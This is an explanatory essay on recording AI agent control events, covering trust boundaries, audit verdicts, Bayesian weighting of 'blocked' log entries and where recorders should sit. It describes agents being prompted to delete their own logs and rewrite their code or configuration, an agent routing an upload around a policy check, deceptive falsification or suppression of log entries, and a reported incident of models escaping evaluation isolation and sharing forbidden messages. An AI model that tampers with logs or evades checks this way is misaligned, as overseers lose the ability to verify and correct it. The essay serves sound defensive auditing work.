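# Recording AI control events outside the controlled system, and what a writable enforcement log can show

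## Control events, enforcement logs and the trust boundary

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out with a tool (a shell, a browser, an email account) and returns the result to the model, and the loop continues until the task ends. People who deploy agents put limits on them. Software or a person may refuse an action, permit it, approve it on request, withdraw a permission or stop the agent. Each such decision or act is a *control event*. An *enforcement log* is the record that a control keeps of its own decisions.

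Suppose an agent working on a company's files asks to upload one of them to an outside storage service. A check refuses the request, and a line reading "blocked" appears in a log. If the agent, or any software it can alter, could have written or changed that line or deleted nearby ones, the line is evidence that something blocked the upload but does not prove it.

### The path of one tool call

To start the upload, the model writes a structured text message that names a tool and its arguments, here the file and the destination. A program around the model, called the *harness*, reads the message and calls the tool. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines the harness as the runtime infrastructure around the model and includes in it a store for conversation history, logs and traces. So the program that acts on the model's behalf usually also records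 what the model did.

Before the upload runs, a policy check compares the request with a rule, such as "no company files to outside domains". If the rule allows the request, the tool runs, often inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses a process can reach. The traffic may then pass through a proxy, a relay server that can block certain destinations, on its way to the storage service. In the example, the check refuses the request, so none of the later steps should happen. The harness returns the refusal to the model, which may try something else.

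| Step | What happens to an upload request | Who could write a record |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model produces the request as text | The company that hosts the model, if it keeps copies of the calls |
| Harness | The harness reads the request and calls the tool | The harness, in its transcript or session log |
| Policy check | The check allows or refuses the request | The check, in its enforcement log |
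| Sandbox | The tool runs within set limits | The operating system, which can log processes, file access and connections |
| Proxy | The traffic leaves the machine, or does not | The proxy, with destination and time |
| Storage service | The service accepts or rejects the file | The service, in an access log or an upload receipt |

The *writer* of a record is the party or component that produces its entries. Someone else may store or sign them. If a company copies the harness's log into a locked archive every night and signs each copy, the harness is still the writer. The storage service's receipt also differs from the check's log because it is an *effect record*, evidence of what happened in the world, whereas a "blocked" entry is evidence of what a control decided.

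### Where the boundary runs

The *controlled system* is the agent and everything it can alter, which may include the harness. The *trust boundary* separates what the controlled system can alter from what it cannot. An *outside record* is a record written and stored outside that boundary.

Suppose two firms install the same policy check with the same rule. The first loads it as a plug-in of the harness, where it runs in the agent's process under the agent's user account and appends its decisions to a file that the agent's shell can reach. The second runs it as a service on the host machine, outside the agent's sandbox and under a separate account, and gives the agent no password or file path that leads there. When the check refuses an action, both logs record the refusal with the same word. But only the host service's log is an outside record, and only as long as the sandbox holds, because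 the plug-in's log is on the agent's side of the trust boundary.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, apply this reasoning to the controls that software teams now use: hooks (small programs that the harness runs before a tool call and that can refuse it), checks on a tool's arguments, and lists of permitted models and servers. They grant that these are real controls but point out that all of them sit inside the harness, where the agent can influence them. A session that never loaded a rule still produces code, and nothing in the code shows whether the rule was in force.

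Readers can't reliably tell from a product's name, or from a statement that it ran in a sandbox, which side of the trust boundary a component such as a log is on. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a setup in which a proxy outside the sandbox enforces the sandbox's network rules. Sandboxed commands could not reach a log that the proxy kept in its own space. But Claude Code writes its session transcripts as plain text to the user's home directory, where, Anthropic warns, "OS file permissions are the only protection". Although that warning is about who can read the transcripts, file permissions depend on the user account, so a program running under the user's account can normally write there too unless another rule prevents it. The built-in sandbox also constrains only shell commands, according to Anthropic's guide to sandbox environments, so an operator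 who wants an outer boundary around the whole agent has to run it in a container or virtual machine.

Write access also includes the ability to edit the check's program or settings. An agent with that ability determines what the check will write from then on, even if the old entries are in a locked file. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of access on four open-source agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. An ordinary chat message got OpenClaw, a popular assistant that runs on the user's own machine, to rewrite parts of its own code. The same method got both OpenClaw and IronClaw, a rewrite of OpenClaw that focuses on security, to change their own configuration.

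The trust boundary here is drawn around the agent alone. Employees of the firm that runs the agent can often alter records that the agent cannot, so an auditor who also doubts the firm's team needs a boundary that encloses the team too. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, treats the agent and the team that runs it as one audited party and looks for a second record from a server or gateway controlled by another party.

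### Four questions to put to a log

Financial auditors use the term *occurrence* for whether a recorded event happened, and Zhao takes the term from ISA 315, an international auditing standard. Zhao's example, which uses records constructed for teaching, is a firm whose document agent may send email only after a person has approved the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the agent's log lists a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The server's own log shows a named user approving that grant for the same recipient and file. Four seconds later, the mail gateway logs a delivery and records a fingerprint of the attachment that it computed itself, and the fingerprint matches. The three logs were written by different systems, and they agree. With the agent's log alone, a reader would have no independent evidence that anyone approved the email.

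*Completeness* is a separate property, meaning that every event of the stated kind has an entry. Control events are easily left out of records, and omitting them changes what the remaining entries mean. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that tries to send an email, is refused by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent ran cleanly or worked around a policy. They also acknowledge that coverage of recorded phases cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never took place from one that went unrecorded.

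A check can also miss events because they never pass through it. In the upload example, the agent might respond to the refusal by writing a short script that sends the file directly. *ActPlane* (2026) explains that checks at the harness observe requests that go through it but not what a tool does once it is running, so a subprocess or a compiled program can get past them. The log would then contain one true entry, "blocked", and no trace of the upload that followed. The usual test for completeness is *reconciliation*, matching two records entry by entry, in both directions, to find what either lacks.

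*Integrity* means that nobody has changed the entries since their writer produced them. Nian and colleagues grade it on a scale that runs from no protection, through append-only storage and hash chains (in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before), to digital signatures. Another party can also hold a *checkpoint*, a short fingerprint of the log at one moment, so that later rewriting can be detected. These measures protect entries whether or not they are true. According to Kainan and Hershman, a valid signature shows that a known signer produced a fixed set of data, but not that the data include every relevant fact or that the claims in them are true. For example, a harness can write "blocked" when no check ran and still give that entry a valid signature.

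Even a truthful, complete and unaltered enforcement log records only decisions, so it cannot show whether the control worked. The check may have refused after the file had already left, or refused one route while another stayed open. To learn whether the file arrived, someone has to consult an effect record, here the storage service's own list of uploads. The file's absence from that list is evidence that it did not arrive only if the list is also complete, covering every account and route the agent could have used.

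A log entry can corroborate a claim or prove it. *Corroboration* makes a claim more likely, but the claim could still be false. *Proof* establishes a stated claim under stated assumptions. An entry of "blocked" written by the agent itself corroborates the claim that a check refused the upload. A gateway's delivery entry can prove that an email left the firm, assuming that the gateway records accurately and that the agent cannot alter or forge its records. If either assumption fails, the entry only corroborates the claim.

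### How current agents keep their logs

In ordinary computing, operators have long protected logs from the programs they record. An operating system can make a log file append-only or restrict the log directory to privileged accounts. Pirch and colleagues compared AI agents against that practice, treating the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the operating system's core. They found that most agents keep a plain-text JSON log without comparable protection. Tools can overwrite it, and so can skills, which are add-on packages that users install to extend an agent's abilities. In many of these agents, the model's instructions, tools, memory and file access all share a single trust domain, so no internal boundary protects the log.

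Pirch and colleagues compared OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot (a deliberately small agent) and NemoClaw (Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a container). They rated protected system logging as absent in the first three and partial in NemoClaw. To test the protection, a tester told the agent a secret, which the session log recorded, and then asked the agent over the chat channel to delete the log's contents. An attack counted as a success if it worked at least once in three attempts. This one succeeded against OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw but failed against Nanobot. A related attack on the agents' audit functions succeeded against OpenClaw and NemoClaw and did not apply to the other two.

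The agents' labels were a poor guide to whether their logs survived. Nanobot, the minimal agent, kept its log, possibly because it ran with its optional sandbox switched on. NemoClaw, which was built for security, lost its log. Its container protects the host from the agent, but it doesn't protect the log, which sits inside the container with the agent. Changing the model made little difference. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the log attack on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models, including GPT-5.5, it succeeded in five of the six combinations.

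The study is limited to four open-source assistants, mostly in their default settings, in the versions of spring 2026. It excludes coding agents on the ground that their environments are more tightly controlled. Such products also change quickly. OpenClaw's documentation page *Secrets, storage, and logs* now lists a database file as the place where session transcripts are stored and the older text files as legacy. A process with write permission can alter a database as well as a text file. The same page advises operators to "treat disk access as the trust boundary" and to run agents under separate user accounts or on separate machines. This advice is meant to keep private data from being read, but the separation protects the log equally well. The gap extends beyond these four products. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a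 record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

### Faults as well as intent

The deletions in those tests happened because someone asked for them, but many gaps arise without anyone trying to hide anything. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for programming tasks, and compared its records with a second log that they kept outside it. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one other kind of rejected reply left tool calls out of the record in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The missing rejection is a control event, yet every affected record looked orderly. Across all the harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader,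 and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

In another of Zhao's constructed cases, a storage migration loses one hour of the authorization server's log, so no surviving record contains an approval for an email sent in that hour. Zhao declines to call the email a violation, since the approval may have been given and its record lost, and reports the lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping.

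The same caution applies when two records disagree. Zhao describes a signed agent log that passes every integrity test and lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Choosing among these explanations requires another record, such as the gateway's log of which program connected to send the message.

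## What a log the controlled system can write does and does not establish

An auditor has to decide which claim to test before opening a log. Zhao's email case starts from the kind of statement firms publish, "a person approves every external email". The statement doesn't specify a policy, dates or records, so two careful auditors could read the same files and reach different verdicts. The operator could also narrow the claim afterwards to fit the surviving records, for instance by deciding that an email without a matching approval had never been in scope.

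### Fixing the claim before reading

Zhao calls a claim *auditable* when it specifies four things before anyone reads a record. "Our agent is safe" fails that test immediately. The email statement passes once someone fills in the missing parts:

| Element | Entry for the email claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint before the email goes out |
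| Actions and period | All of the agent's emails to outside addresses that carried an attachment, from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | The agent's log (the agent); the grant log (the authorization server); the delivery log (the mail gateway) |
| Decision rule | The gateway's log, if complete for March, supplies the list of emails, and the server's log should hold a grant for each |

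The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The rewritten claim is narrower than the public one because it excludes emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. A verdict on the March claim therefore doesn't cover "every external email".

A claim about blocking needs the same treatment. "We block uploads" might become "between 1 and 31 March, the policy check refused every request from this agent to send a company file to an outside domain, under version 3 of the upload rule". The check's log can't establish this claim alone, because it lists only the requests that reached the check. Someone also has to find a list of the agent's requests from another writer.

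Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, adds a field worth copying for what the evidence does not establish even if every assumption holds. For a recorded approval, the entry might be that the record does not show whether the approver understood the consequences. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls for a similar statement in records of organizations' decisions on unsettled claims.

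For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, Zhao allows three verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that an authenticated action in scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should hold it must be complete for the relevant period.
- *Supported*: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action conforms.
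- *Undecidable*: anything else. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the question.

*Operational Identity* (2026) proposes an audit with a third verdict comparable to "undecidable", and gives that verdict the same standing as no examination. This is because privacy rules, trade secrets and restricted access often stop an auditor from deciding, and if reports grouped those results with passes, a system that nobody can examine would look like one that conforms. Readers can easily mistake "undecidable" for a mild form of "supported", particularly in a summary that counts only violations.

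Sometimes the difficulty lies in the policy, and better records would not help. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, wrote a program to check hospital logs against the US health privacy rule, HIPAA. The program uses the log to classify each elementary statement in the policy as true, false or unknown, and returns any part of the policy it cannot decide. They estimated that it could settle every elementary statement in 17 of the 84 clauses on transmitting health information. Many of the other clauses depend on somebody's belief or purpose, which a log of messages does not contain. A rule that an agent must disclose "no identifying information" has the same problem.

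### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao proves that a log written only by the audited party can never justify the verdict "supported" for a claim about every action. In the proof's model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions but never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. The model also assumes that when an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

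Two more definitions are needed. A *world* is one possible history of the period, together with the records it left, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. The argument then takes five steps:

1. An agent's log contains two emails, a and b, each with a valid grant. The rule reads this log and nothing else.
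2. In one world, the agent sent only a and b, so the claim that every email had a grant is true.
3. In another world, the agent also sent c, which had no grant, and left it out of the log. The claim is false.
4. The log is identical in both worlds, so the rule returns the same verdict in both.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the world with c, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world without it. A sound rule has to return "undecidable".

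The length of the log makes no difference. A log with a million conforming entries would look the same if one violation had gone unrecorded, but the claim that every action conformed would be false. Signing the log does not help either, because the signature covers only the entries that the audited party submitted, and the unrecorded violation is not among them.

A rule that also reads an independent record can still fall short. According to Zhao, the rule cannot support a claim if a violating action could have happened without changing the independent records it reads. For example, a mail gateway's log can reveal an email missing from the writable log, but not a file that the agent uploaded through a browser. To support a claim about both routes, an auditor needs independent records that cover both.

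The agent's log alone also cannot establish that a person approved an action. The model rules out invented actions, but it allows the agent's log to contain an approval that nobody gave. If that log is the only record of the approval, there is a matching world in which no person approved anything, so no sound rule can return "supported".

The upload example has the same problem. The log contains one truthful "blocked" entry whether the agent gave up or sent the file by a route that bypassed the check, so the log cannot establish whether the file left the company.

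Computer scientists met this limit in networks of machines long before anyone applied it to AI agents. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which each machine keeps a tamper-evident log of its messages and other machines replay that log through a reference copy of the program. Replay exposes a machine that broke the protocol, provided the fault affected a message that some correct machine observed. But replay tests only what a machine did with its input, so a faulty weather station can report a light breeze as a gale and pass. Catching the error takes another station nearby or a satellite image. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* gives the example of a storage machine that falsely reports a full disk. A harness that reports "the check refused" is in much the same position, because a reader of its log cannot see the check.

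### One exception against a whole month

The three matching logs described earlier, from Zhao's email case, concern an email of 4 March. P-7 requires approval before sending, and the authorization server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, three seconds before the agent logged the email. The grant also lists the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, so the person cannot have approved some other file. This email therefore met the policy, but the March claim is unsupported until someone matches every other delivery in the gateway's log in the same way.

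Two days later the agent sent an attachment to a press address. Its own log has a confirmation from the chat interface under the user's account but lists no grant. The gateway recorded the delivery, with a fingerprint that matches the agent's entry. The authorization server's log has no grant for it. If that log is complete for the period when the server could have issued one, this delivery contradicts the March claim, however many other emails were properly approved.

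The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation that the user had clicked "yes", but P-7 requires a grant from the server, so the email violated P-7. AIMS, a draft standard on identity for AI agents from an Internet Engineering Task Force working group, likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The user may well have clicked "yes" and meant it, and the violation does not establish what the user intended or who is legally responsible.

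In the case where the signed log lists three emails and the gateway's log lists four, Zhao returns "undecidable" for the fourth email, even though the server has no grant for it. The email may not be in scope, because its only link to the agent is an account that other people can use. In the press email violation, which also lacked a grant, the agent's own log confirmed that the agent had sent the email. A gateway log that identified the sending program could show whether the agent sent the fourth email. The signed log's valid signature cannot, because no outside party held a checkpoint, so the operator could have rebuilt the whole chain without an entry for that email.

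Comparing the two emails shows that an agent may benefit from leaving an unapproved email out of the record. Recording it produces a contradiction, while omitting it may produce only a finding of "undecidable". Zhao raises the question of who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information. There is a good case that the operator should, because the operator chose which records would exist and who would write them, and would otherwise benefit from keeping poor records.

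Brömme proposes measuring such gaps by coverage, which is M divided by N, where N is the number of events that should have a record and M is the number that do. If N is the four emails recorded by the gateway, the agent's log has a coverage of three out of four, or 0.75. If N is taken from the agent's log itself, coverage is three out of three, or 1, because the missing email is counted in neither M nor N. Brömme therefore insists that N come from an independent source, such as a workflow specification or a gateway rule. Even a coverage of 1 does not prove that the log is complete, and the 0.75 here is provisional because a person may have sent the fourth email.

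Logicians call a rule of the form "this never happens" a *safety property*. One bad event refutes such a rule, but a run of good events doesn't prove it. Garg and colleagues designed a program that finds a violation as early as possible if the log is complete up to that point. When the program checks a rule about every message, its output includes the part of the rule that still has to be checked for messages not yet in the log. They also describe logs with no record of some past moments, from which nobody can verify that a condition always held.

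Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for support. Nobody has yet tested the method on real records. The chapter outlines a possible test, which involves planting known violations, deleting some of the records, re-signing a trimmed log, and counting the wrong verdicts.

### What one "blocked" entry is worth

The proof concerns what a log can establish with certainty, but operators and investigators often have to act without certainty, and a writable log is still evidence. The usual way to weigh it is with the odds form of Bayes' theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives as posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds. The prior odds are the probability that the check blocked the request divided by the probability that it didn't, both judged before anyone looks at the log. The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding a "blocked"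 entry if the check did block the request, divided by the probability of finding one if it didn't.

For illustration, suppose a request of this kind has a 90% chance of being stopped (prior odds of 9 to 1), and the check writes "blocked" for 99% of the requests it stops.

| | The system cannot write the log | The system can write the log |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of a block | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
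| Probability of the entry after a real block | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the entry without a block | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood ratio | 990 | 4.95 |
| Odds after reading the entry | 8,910 to 1 | about 45 to 1 |

For example, out of 10,000 requests, the check stops 9,000 and writes 8,910 true "blocked" entries. The other 1,000 requests get through, and one of them has a false "blocked" entry in the protected log, compared with 200 in the writable log. A reader who picks a "blocked" entry at random therefore has about one chance in 8,900 of picking a false one from the protected log and about one in 46 from the writable log.

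Much of the confidence behind the odds of 45 to 1 was there before anyone opened the log. Investigators are usually called in because something has gone wrong. If an outside service has reported receiving the file, the odds that the check blocked the upload might start at 1 to 9. The protected entry would still raise them to 110 to 1, but the writable entry would raise them only to 0.55 to 1, so the upload probably went through despite the word "blocked" in the log.

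The 0.2 is also not a fixed property of the log. A fault produces false entries at roughly the same rate whatever is at stake, but a deceptive system will write them when it has something to hide. An auditor can therefore learn little from a low error rate on routine requests about how accurate the log is in those cases. If the system wrote "blocked" after 99% of the uploads that got through, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the entry would give no evidence of whether an upload was blocked.

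*A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010), an introduction to reasoning about forensic evidence, stresses that people should update their beliefs on everything they know about a piece of evidence, including how they acquired it. Here, the evidence is that a file the agent could edit contains the word "blocked", which supports a weaker inference than knowing that the check blocked the request.

### A second log from the same writer

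Many operators keep several logs of a run, such as a transcript, an event database, and perhaps a monitoring dashboard from another vendor. A "blocked" entry in a second log justifies multiplying by 4.95 again, which would raise the odds from 45 to about 220 to 1, only if errors in the two logs are independent.

D'Agostini's derivation shows that when two pieces of evidence may be related, the second has to be weighed given the first. Suppose the harness writes both logs, and repeats a true entry from the first log in the second 99% of the time and a false entry 95% of the time. The second log then multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.95, about 1.04, which raises them from 45 to 1 to about 46 to 1. An entry from a recorder outside the system, with a false-entry probability of 0.001 and errors unrelated to the harness's, would instead multiply the odds by 990, to about 44,000 to 1.

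The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the multiplication error in the British case of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons died in 1996 and 1998. A paediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in such a family at 1 in 8,543 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring assumes that the deaths are independent, but genetic or environmental factors may predispose a family to such deaths. A jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal later reversed the conviction. Two logs from one harness have the harness as a common cause, so their reports "stand or fall together", in a phrase from *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013).

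Every dashboard that takes its data from SWE-agent would also be missing the tool calls that SWE-agent rejected and never saved.

A second log from a different product is independent of the first only if it also gets its information in a different way. D'Agostini notes that running a repeat medical test in another laboratory is not enough to make it independent, because the principle of measurement has to be independent too. For an upload, a vendor's dashboard that receives its events from the harness adds little. A network monitor on the host observes the traffic directly, so it can be right even when the harness is wrong.

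*Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) finds a similar pattern in the witness testimony of the Sacco and Vanzetti case, an American murder trial of the 1920s. The force of a witness named Wade's testimony depended partly on the credibility of another witness, Pelser, and it had value to the extent that Pelser was not credible. An auditor choosing a second record can similarly ask whether that record would look any different if the harness's log were false.

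Independent writers also corroborate each other more strongly when they agree on something unusual. According to *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), two witnesses with the same odd story can reinforce each other, because two liars working separately would rarely invent the same one. Two log records could both contain the word "blocked" by accident, but an attachment's fingerprint is a long string that two systems will almost never share unless they handled the same file. So if the mail gateway computes its own fingerprint, a match with the agent's is strong evidence about which file went out. If one program had copied the fingerprint into both logs, the match would add almost nothing.

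Separate log writers can still cover for each other. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, machine C breaks the protocol and only machine B sees it. B doesn't report it and sends machine A a message that looks correct, so A cannot expose C. Similarly, if two agents work for the same operator and each writes its own log, one could hide the other's violations from an auditor.

### Entries against the writer's interest

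A writable log can give stronger evidence against its writer than for it. Suppose the log in the upload example contains "upload completed". If the upload went through, the system might write that entry 79% of the time, write a false "blocked" 20% of the time and write nothing in the remaining 1%. If the check had stopped the upload, the system would have little reason to record a completed one, and the entry might appear only through a fault, say once in a thousand cases. The likelihood ratio in favour of an upload is then 790, which raises the odds of an upload from 1:9 to about 88:1. In the same log, a "blocked" entry had a likelihood ratio of only 4.95 in favour of a block.

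Zhao's model assumes an extreme version of this idea, that the audited party never records an action it did not take. The verdict on the press email depends on that assumption, because the agent's own entry is the evidence that the agent, rather than another user of the account, sent it.

Real systems can break the assumption. A harness may log "sent" when it hands a message to a mail server that then rejects it. Someone who has gained control of an agent might have it confess to a small violation to distract from a larger one. Dai and colleagues easily made a harness called aider add sentences the model never produced.

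Without the assumption that no log entries are invented, a rule that could not soundly return "supported" before still cannot, because allowing invented entries only adds possible worlds. But some contradictions become weaker. For example, a person could have sent the press email from the shared account, and the agent's entry for it could be false. The auditor would then need the gateway to identify the program that sent that email as well.

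Whether a log entry is against its writer's interest also depends on what the auditor is checking. "Deployment completed" counts against an agent accused of deploying without permission, but it helps an agent whose operator judges it by finished tasks. In the second case, the entry deserves no more trust than "blocked" does here.

### Four powers over a log

A system with write access to the log may be able to *edit* existing entries, *delete* them, *append* new ones, or *suppress* entries before they are recorded. These powers do different kinds of damage, so each row below assumes that the system has only the power named and that the control otherwise records every decision accurately.

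| Power | Example | What an entry can still show | What a missing entry can still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | "Allowed" becomes "blocked" | That the control recorded some decision, but not which one | Little, because an edited entry may have replaced it |
| Delete | An "allowed" entry disappears | That the control made the decision stated | Little, unless numbering or an older copy reveals the gap |
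| Append | A false "approved" entry appears | Little by itself, because true and false entries look alike | That the control recorded no such decision |
| Suppress | The system switches off the check or goes around it | That the control made the decision stated | Nothing, and the numbering has no gap |

Dai and colleagues sort false records into *omissions*, *rewrites* and *fabrications*. Deleting or suppressing entries produces omissions, editing them produces rewrites, and appending false ones produces fabrications. In practice, it matters to an auditor whether a claim relies on an entry being present or absent. "A person approved this email" relies on an approval entry, which the system could have appended or created by editing another entry. "The check never allowed an upload" relies on there being no "allowed" entry, but the system could have deleted, edited or suppressed one.

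The odds calculation also works when the log has no entry. Suppose the claim is that the agent uploaded nothing, the log shows no upload, and the prior odds are again 9 to 1 in favor of the claim. If a real upload goes unrecorded 1% of the time, the lack of an entry raises the odds to 900 to 1. If the system can delete or suppress entries, and a real upload goes unrecorded 20% of the time, the odds rise only to 45 to 1.

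A log can still support some conclusions if the controlled system has only limited power to change it. If the system can only delete or suppress entries, any violation that remains in the log is genuine and can contradict a claim. If it can only append entries, it cannot remove the control's record of a violation, although it can surround that record with false approvals. If the log's storage service independently assigns each entry's time and position, the log will show when the system added an approval after the event.

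If the system can edit the log, the auditor's verdict may also depend on when they read it. Garg and colleagues assumed that logs only grow, so a statement can go from unknown to true or false but can never change again. With edit access, the system can change a request's entry from "allowed" on Monday to "blocked" on Tuesday, and an auditor who reads the log on Wednesday sees an orderly record. A copy that somebody else took on Monday would expose the change.

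Common protections limit only some of these powers. *Auditable Agents* defines append-only storage as storage in which nobody can delete or reorder entries, and Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Even good protection of this kind does not stop the system from appending a false entry or withholding a true one. When Dai and colleagues made aider write false entries as it ran, its hash chain still verified on all 28 records. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a control from NIST, the US standards institute, that covers unauthorized modification and deletion of audit information. An operator could fully meet that requirement and still have a log that lacks the decisive event.

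An operator who cannot remove all four powers can start with the ones that would undermine the claim the log is meant to support. The operator has to stop the agent from appending and editing to rely on recorded approvals, and from editing, deleting and suppressing entries to rely on the absence of recorded violations. Suppression is the hardest to prevent because an agent can send its upload around the check without touching the log, so file permissions don't stop it.

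## Placing the recorder where the agent cannot reach it

An agent can send its upload around the check, so operators have to consider where a recorder sits as well as its file permissions. A recorder is well placed if the agent cannot alter its program, settings or stored entries, and if the events it is meant to record cannot happen without passing it.

Putting a recorder out of the agent's reach does not ensure that it captures every action. For example, a firm may send its proxy's log to a server the agent cannot reach, but if the agent's machine has a second internet connection, the log will not include uploads over that connection. Conversely, a hook in the harness may run before every tool call, but the agent may be able to edit it.

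The second property always concerns a stated kind of event. A proxy that every connection must pass through supports claims about connections, but not about which files the agent read.

### The reference monitor

Both properties come from early work on access control. The US Air Force asked a panel how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might write a program to take it over. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the panel's conclusions. The panel based its answer on the *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

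Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, generalized the requirement to invoke the check every time into a design principle called *complete mediation*. Under this principle, a system must check that every access to every object is authorized. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a course page about the paper, calls the principle the core of access control today.

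A reference monitor decides whether to allow an action, whereas a recorder may only observe it. Both fail in the same way if an agent can alter or avoid them. Many designs combine the two in one component so that each decision produces its own log entry.

Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write data on a device. Most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the whole operating system as part of the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

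Harness hooks have a similar gap, because they check the request to start a shell but not what the shell then runs. Counting the shell as part of the monitor would mean also counting every program the shell can start.

The reference monitor also depends on conditions it does not supply, which Anderson lists as correct identification of every user, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. The shared email account in Zhao's example shows why identification matters for agents too.

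### Five placements

The table compares five positions for a recorder, starting with the one closest to the agent.

| Placement | What it can record | What it misses | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | Each tool call that reaches it, with arguments, result and any refusal | What a tool does once it is running; sessions that never loaded the hook | The harness and everything else the agent can alter |
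| Collector outside the agent's tools | Events that the harness sends, or calls that pass through the collector | Events that nobody sends; calls by another route | The collector, its storage and its signing key; also the harness, if it supplies the events |
| Host of a virtual machine | Whatever crosses the machine's edge, such as connections and returned files | Activity inside the machine; the content of most encrypted traffic | The host, the virtualization software and their administrators |
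| Hardware-protected virtual machine | Calls to models, tools and other agents, with arguments | What an outside tool does after receiving a call | The chip makers and the privileged software inside the machine |
| Receiving service | The action as it arrived, and its effect | Refused attempts that never arrived; actions at other services | The service and its way of identifying the agent |

In the upload example, a hook can record the file, the destination and the refusal, but it doesn't record the script that the agent runs next. The host of a virtual machine can record the script's connection to the storage service, although it may not be able to identify the file sent. The storage service can record the file, with a fingerprint and a time. It has no record of the refusal, because a refused upload never arrives. The service's log can therefore contradict a "blocked" entry but can't confirm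 that a check ran.

The best position for a recorder depends on what the operator needs to show. The operator needs a recorder at the check to show that the check refused a request, and one at a point that every route out must pass through to show that no file left the machine.

### Collectors and the gate behind them

Many operators start with a collector because they can add it to a harness they already run. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose one as part of *agentic process evidence*, a signed statement that links agent sessions to their outcome, such as a code change. The collector can subscribe to the harness's hooks, read the harness's transcript, or act as a proxy between the agent and its models and tools. It then sends the session logs to a registry, and the signed statement includes a fingerprint of each log.

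Kainan and Hershman treat the collector as trusted and require its log store and signing key to be out of reach of the agent's tools. The agent then cannot change an entry after the collector has stored it. But hooks and transcripts pass through the harness before they reach the collector, so an agent that can alter the harness can also alter what the collector receives. A proxy does not rely on the harness's reports, but it records only the calls that pass through it.

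To deal with missing records, the design adds a gate on the platform where the organization merges or deploys code. The gate identifies each change independently and blocks it if there is no signed evidence about it. An agent whose session never reached the collector may still write code, but that code can't go into production without the evidence. GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if it reports "skipped" or "neutral", so the evidence check has to report a failure when the evidence is missing.

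The gate only covers outcomes that have to pass through it. It may not catch a file leak during a session, because the agent may produce an acceptable code change or none at all. If three sessions contributed to a change but the statement lists only two, the evidence will still pass as valid, and the gate has no direct way to detect the third session. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but do not report on a system in operation.

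The registry also needs protection from the agent. Kainan and Hershman describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped the isolation of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used an internal installation of Artifactory, JFrog's registry software, to exchange messages they were not supposed to share. The session logs in the proposal's sample statements are also stored in Artifactory. Coding agents often have a legitimate reason to use a registry, such as fetching packages, so an operator has to make sure the same credentials do not let them write to the log repository.

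An independent review of that incident also found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A collector that copies such a transcript will copy the spoofed calls too.

### Recording from beneath a virtual machine

A *virtual machine* is a computer simulated in software. Its operating system, called the guest, runs as if it had its own hardware, while the host underneath controls what that hardware does. Anderson's panel had already named virtual machines as one way to build a secure shared computer.

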